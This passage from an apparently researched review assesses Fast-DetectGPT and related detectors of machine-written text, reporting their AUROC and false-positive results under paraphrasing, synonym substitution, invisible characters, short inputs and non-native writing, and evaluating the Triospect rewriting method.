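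In the white-box tests, AdaDetectGPT raised Fast-DetectGPT's average AUROC from 0.857 to 0.886 on Wikipedia passages, from 0.889 to 0.923 on stories and from 0.801 to 0.838 on news. In the black-box tests, the gains were only 0.002 on GPT-4o and 0.004 on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The improvement of up to 37% that the AdaDetectGPT paper highlights is relative.

As a white-box baseline in Zhou and colleagues' tests, Fast-DetectGPT averaged 0.801 on news, compared with 0.982 in the 2023 tests, which used the same five families of source model. Zhou and colleagues gave the models the first 120 tokens of each human passage instead of 30 and asked for up to 200 tokens, either in total or in the continuation, so a larger part of each machine passage may have been human writing. Other differences between the experiments may also have contributed to the lower score.

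### The released code and online demo

The group has published its code and an online demo. In the instructions from early 2025, Bao and colleagues use GPT-Neo for both sampling and scoring by default and recommend adding GPT-J for more accurate results. A later summary of the code, SourcePulse's *fast-detect-gpt*, lists Falcon-7B for sampling and Falcon-7B-Instruct for scoring as the best pair, but gives GPT-Neo as the default for the local demo. The released version of *Binoculars* uses the same two Falcon models.

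The local demo also converts the score into a probability that a machine wrote the text. In Bao and colleagues' example, a short news passage scores 1.93, which the demo converts to 87%. The probability depends on how common machine text is. If the conversion assumes equal numbers of human and machine passages, as in the test sets, the same score would mean a probability of about 43% in a collection where one passage in ten is machine-written.

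## Tests on independent benchmarks, rewritten text and human writers

People often edit machine-written text before anyone checks it, and many run their own writing through grammar checkers and other software. Either can change a passage's score, so a detector that works on unaltered text may miss reworded machine text or wrongly flag edited human text.

### The original paraphrase test

Bao and colleagues tried a paraphrase attack, which rewords machine-written text without changing its meaning before it reaches the detector. They used a T5 model to reword each sentence of ChatGPT's news articles, stories and biomedical answers. Fast-DetectGPT's average AUROC fell from 0.964 to 0.872, while DetectGPT's fell from 0.834 to 0.552, close to chance. The lower figures come from versions that used GPT-2 as the scoring model. With GPT-Neo, the scoring model in the main tests, Fast-DetectGPT's average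 fell from 0.962 to 0.867. The loss was small for news (0.991 to 0.965) and large for biomedical answers (0.902 to 0.717).

The T5 model reworded one sentence at a time, so the new sentences often fitted together badly. Bao and colleagues suspect that this loss of coherence caused most of the drop. To test this, they randomly swapped two neighbouring words in every sentence of more than 20 words. The average AUROC with GPT-Neo fell to 0.857, about as far as under the paraphrase attack, which they took as confirmation.

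The check doesn't isolate the cause. Swapping words disrupts the order within a sentence, whereas the suspected problem lies between sentences. It also creates improbable tokens, which lower the score even if the passage stays coherent. Paraphrasing replaces many of ChatGPT's word choices with another model's, which alone could lower the score. The two changes also affected news and stories differently. News fell to 0.860 under swapping and 0.965 under paraphrasing, while stories fell to 0.962 and 0.919. Sentence length may explain part of this, since short sentences had no swaps. A cleaner test would shuffle whole sentences without changing their wording.

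### Altering human text as well

That experiment, like most tests of this kind, compared altered machine text with unaltered human text. Shill and Nandi altered both kinds of text. They sampled 1,440 human and 720 machine documents from each of two benchmarks: RAID, which has text from 11 generators, and DetectRL, which covers four kinds of text and four generators. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of unaltered human documents and used the same threshold for the altered documents.

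The table gives their results on RAID for Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo. The first AUROC column compares altered machine text with unaltered human text, and the second compares it with human text altered in the same way.

| Change | AUROC, human text unaltered | AUROC, both altered | Machine text caught | Human text flagged after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.83 | 69% | 1% |
| Paraphrase | 0.91 | 0.73 | 59% | 20% |
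| Synonym substitution | 0.58 | 0.77 | 22% | under 1% |
| Invisible characters | 0.69 | 0.64 | 6% | 2% |

In the paraphrase row, AUROC rose from 0.828 to 0.913 while detection fell from 69% to 59%. Both can happen because AUROC also depends on how the missed texts score relative to human ones. Machine texts above the threshold outscore nearly all human texts, so for the overall AUROC to be 0.828, the 31% below it must have outscored only about 45% of human texts on average. After paraphrasing, the 41% below the threshold outscored about 79%. Paraphrasing therefore pushed some high-scoring texts below the threshold and raised many of the lowest-scoring ones, though not enough for them to be flagged. Shill and Nandi conclude that the paraphraser leaves its own signature on the text, which makes the scores more uniform.

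Many of those low scores probably came from older base models. On unaltered RAID text, AUROC ranged from 1.000 for GPT-4 with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, to 0.425 for a base model called MPT with random sampling. This fits the earlier calculation that text sampled at random from a model's own predictions scores zero on average. Shill and Nandi found that the choice of generator and decoding method affected AUROC more than any alteration did for eight of their nine detectors.

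A person who puts an essay they wrote themselves through this paraphraser faces a false positive rate of about 20% instead of 1% (last column). On DetectRL, the rate was 14% for paraphrased human documents and 13% for polished ones. Paraphrasing machine text in that benchmark raised its detection rate from 65% to 72%. These results are for a single pass of one general-purpose paraphraser, DIPPER.

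Synonym substitution, which replaced about a fifth of the words, did far more to hide machine text. It lowered the average machine score by about the original gap between the machine and human averages, and the average human score by about two-thirds of that gap. Machine scores fell more because machine text originally contains more high-probability words. The substitution barely changed the AUROCs of the two trained classifiers, but at the 1% threshold they caught only 16% and 17% of the altered machine text, compared with 22% for Fast-DetectGPT.

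### Short texts

The 2023 length tests did not settle how well a fixed threshold would work on short passages. Shill and Nandi cut some RAID documents to 50 words and kept the threshold the same. Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate fell from 72% to 32%, while its false positive rate stayed at 1%.

This drop is expected because the score depends on length. For short texts, the main risk with Fast-DetectGPT is therefore missing machine writing, rather than falsely flagging human writing. Binoculars, whose ratio doesn't depend on length, kept a stable detection rate. RADAR, one of the trained classifiers, made the opposite error and flagged 61% of 50-word human texts.

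### Invisible characters and the Falcon pair

Software can insert invisible characters that change how a language model divides text into tokens. Shill and Nandi tested their effect on Fast-DetectGPT using GPT-Neo and the pair of Falcon models that they describe as the released code's default. The Falcon pair did better on unaltered text, with an AUROC of 0.854 against 0.828 on RAID and 0.942 against 0.902 on DetectRL. But after they added invisible characters to RAID's human-written documents, the Falcon pair flagged 99.9% of them as machine-generated, compared with 2% for GPT-Neo.

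A conventional test, which compares altered machine text with unaltered human text, would have missed this failure. The Falcon pair also gave very high scores to machine text with invisible characters, so its AUROC in that test was 1.00. The AUROC was only 0.58 when the human text had the same change.

The 99.9% is an extreme case. The altered documents shared essentially no three-character sequences with the originals, which implies far more invisible characters than ordinary formatting is likely to leave. When Shill and Nandi removed these characters and standardised the text, all nine detectors in their main comparison regained at least 99% of their original detection rate. They didn't repeat this with Fast-DetectGPT's Falcon pair, but cleaning restored 97% of the documents exactly, so Fast-DetectGPT's scores should recover too. Synonym substitution can't be reversed this way, because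 a program can't determine which words the original contained.

### Expert readers and commercial detectors

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, compared Fast-DetectGPT with human readers and two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero. They used five batches of 60 nonfiction articles, half from American publications and half machine-written under the same titles. Five people who often used language models for writing judged every article, and their majority vote was the human verdict. Fast-DetectGPT used a threshold meant to flag 5% of human-written texts.

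The table shows the share of machine articles caught in each batch. "Humanized" means that the prompt included instructions designed to evade detection.

| Detector | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, humanized | Human articles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of expert readers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% | 0 of 150 |
| Pangram | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 3 of 150 |
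| GPTZero | 100% | 97% | 100% | 77% | 47% | 1 of 150 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 100% | 97% | 57% | 87% | 23% | 3 of 150 |

Fast-DetectGPT did well on unaltered text and caught more of o1-pro's ordinary articles than GPTZero did. Its weakness was rewriting, where both commercial products beat it. Each batch had only 30 machine articles, so one article changes a figure by 3.3 points, but the gap between 57% and 100% is 13 articles. (Across all five batches Fast-DetectGPT caught 109 of 150, or 73%. The paper gives its overall rate as 80%, which doesn't match the results by batch.)

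The readers did better with experience and when they voted as a group. Four people who didn't use language models for writing caught 57% of the machine articles in the first batch and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones. One expert caught only 17% of o1-pro's ordinary articles and none of the humanized ones. Each judgment cost $2, so a five-person vote cost $10 per article, which is practical for a disputed essay but not for screening thousands.

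### Newer source models

Results for the same source model can differ widely between tests. For news written by GPT-4o, *DetectZoo* reports an AUROC of 0.601 in one comparison and 0.924 in another. For GPT-4o's stories, the figures are 0.832 and 0.989. A low score on a newer model's text therefore isn't enough to show that the model is harder to detect.

The choice of scoring model may explain some of these differences. Shill and Nandi name the Falcon pair as the default, while *SPADE* (2026) reports that the code repository proposes a pair of Llama 3 models. Two papers that report results for "Fast-DetectGPT" may therefore have used quite different models.

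There is less evidence on models from 2025. In *PADBen*, Zha, Min and Shanu (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to complete sentences, and used it and other models to paraphrase human-written ones. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 across their tasks, though much of the poor result may be due to the texts being only about a sentence long. In *DetectRL-X* (2026), a multilingual benchmark with text from models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Fast-DetectGPT scored lower than Binoculars on Wikipedia and other web text. None of these tests covers the leading models of 2026.

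### Non-native writers

Detectors may wrongly accuse people who write in a second language. The best-known evidence is *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), by Weixin Liang and colleagues. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors made almost no mistakes on the American essays but wrongly flagged an average of 61% of the TOEFL essays. All seven flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, which were more predictable to a language model than the rest.

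Fast-DetectGPT wasn't among the seven because the study came out first. Bao and colleagues cite the study and warn that their detector may share the problem, but they didn't measure its false positive rate on such writers. They suggest switching to models trained on more varied text, but didn't test that either.

The formula adjusts for a predictable topic, but a writer with a small vocabulary may often choose the most likely word, which raises the score. Unusual phrasing and grammatical errors would lower it, so the net effect isn't clear from the formula alone.

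The closest test from the same group used Binoculars. Bao, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Content and Expression*, report that Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.497 on text from non-native writers, no better than chance. Scoring a simplified version of each text raised the AUROC only to 0.521. Fast-DetectGPT combines similar quantities, so it may also do poorly on such text, but these results don't give a false positive rate for either detector.

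### Triospect

The group's main response to rewriting is Triospect, a three-step method that Bao, Rong and colleagues (2026) built on top of existing scores. They reason that rewriting changes a text's wording more than its ideas, so a score based on the ideas should be more stable.

1. A language model writes two new versions of the passage. One simplifies the wording and keeps the content, while the other keeps the style and replaces the main points with a generic topic.
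2. Fast-DetectGPT scores the original and both new versions.
3. A small classifier combines the three scores into a probability that the text is machine-written.

The classifier learns from labelled examples how the three scores are distributed for human and for machine texts. If H and M are the two probability densities at a passage's scores, and λ is the expected number of human texts for each machine text, then

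probability of machine text = M / (λH + M)

Triospect isn't a zero-shot detector under the definition used here, because fitting M requires examples of machine text, although the paper groups it with zero-shot detectors. Twenty pairs of human and machine texts were enough for full performance.

Bao and colleagues tested Triospect on RAID and on their own collection, Humanize-16K. Humanize-16K contains text from six language models before and after rewriting by human editors, language models and commercial tools built to evade detection. Fast-DetectGPT used the Falcon pair throughout.

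| Test set | AUROC, Fast-DetectGPT alone | AUROC, with Triospect | Detection at 1% false positives, alone | Detection at 1% false positives, with Triospect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanize-16K, before rewriting | 0.913 | 0.960 | 81% | 84% |
| Humanize-16K, after rewriting | 0.627 | 0.850 | 31% | 44% |
| RAID, with alterations | 0.800 | 0.891 | 39% | 61% |

The gains are large, but Triospect still misses more than half of the rewritten text in Humanize-16K at a 1% false positive rate. Most of the improvement there comes from the simplified version. On the full collection, the AUROC was 0.898 with the original and simplified versions and 0.901 with all three.

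When Shill and Nandi scored five paraphrases of each document instead of the document itself, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC on otherwise unaltered text fell from 0.95 to 0.81, because paraphrasing had removed much of the difference between human and machine writing. Triospect also rewrites the text, but it keeps the original score and adds the new scores to it.

The Humanize-16K comparison has the weakness that Shill and Nandi criticise, because it tests rewritten machine text against unaltered human text. The group's 2025 paper comes closer to a two-sided test. It used an earlier method with two scores, one for the original text and a content score for a version simplified by GPT-4o. The human side included texts that a language model had polished or restructured, and the machine side included texts rewritten to seem more human. Bao and colleagues report that adding the content score raised Fast-DetectGPT's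 AUROC from 0.711 to 0.855, and its detection rate at 5% false positives from 47% to 59%. This suggests that the content score detects more than traces of rewriting, although the paper doesn't give a separate false positive rate for polished human text.

Triospect didn't help against synonym substitution. A version built on Binoculars made 118 errors, compared with 108 for Binoculars alone. It missed fewer machine texts (99 instead of 108) but wrongly flagged 19 human texts, while Binoculars flagged none. Bao and colleagues explain that swapping single words leaves the three scores closely correlated, so the two extra scores add little information.

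Triospect is also slower than Fast-DetectGPT. With the Falcon pair, it needs six model passes per text instead of two, and a language model must also generate two new versions of the text token by token. Using a small open model, Qwen3-4B, for the rewriting raised the time per text from 0.2 to 2.1 seconds. Limiting each new version to 25 tokens instead of 200 cut this to 0.5 seconds, but detection on RAID at 1% false positives fell from 61% to 42%, only three points above Fast-DetectGPT alone.
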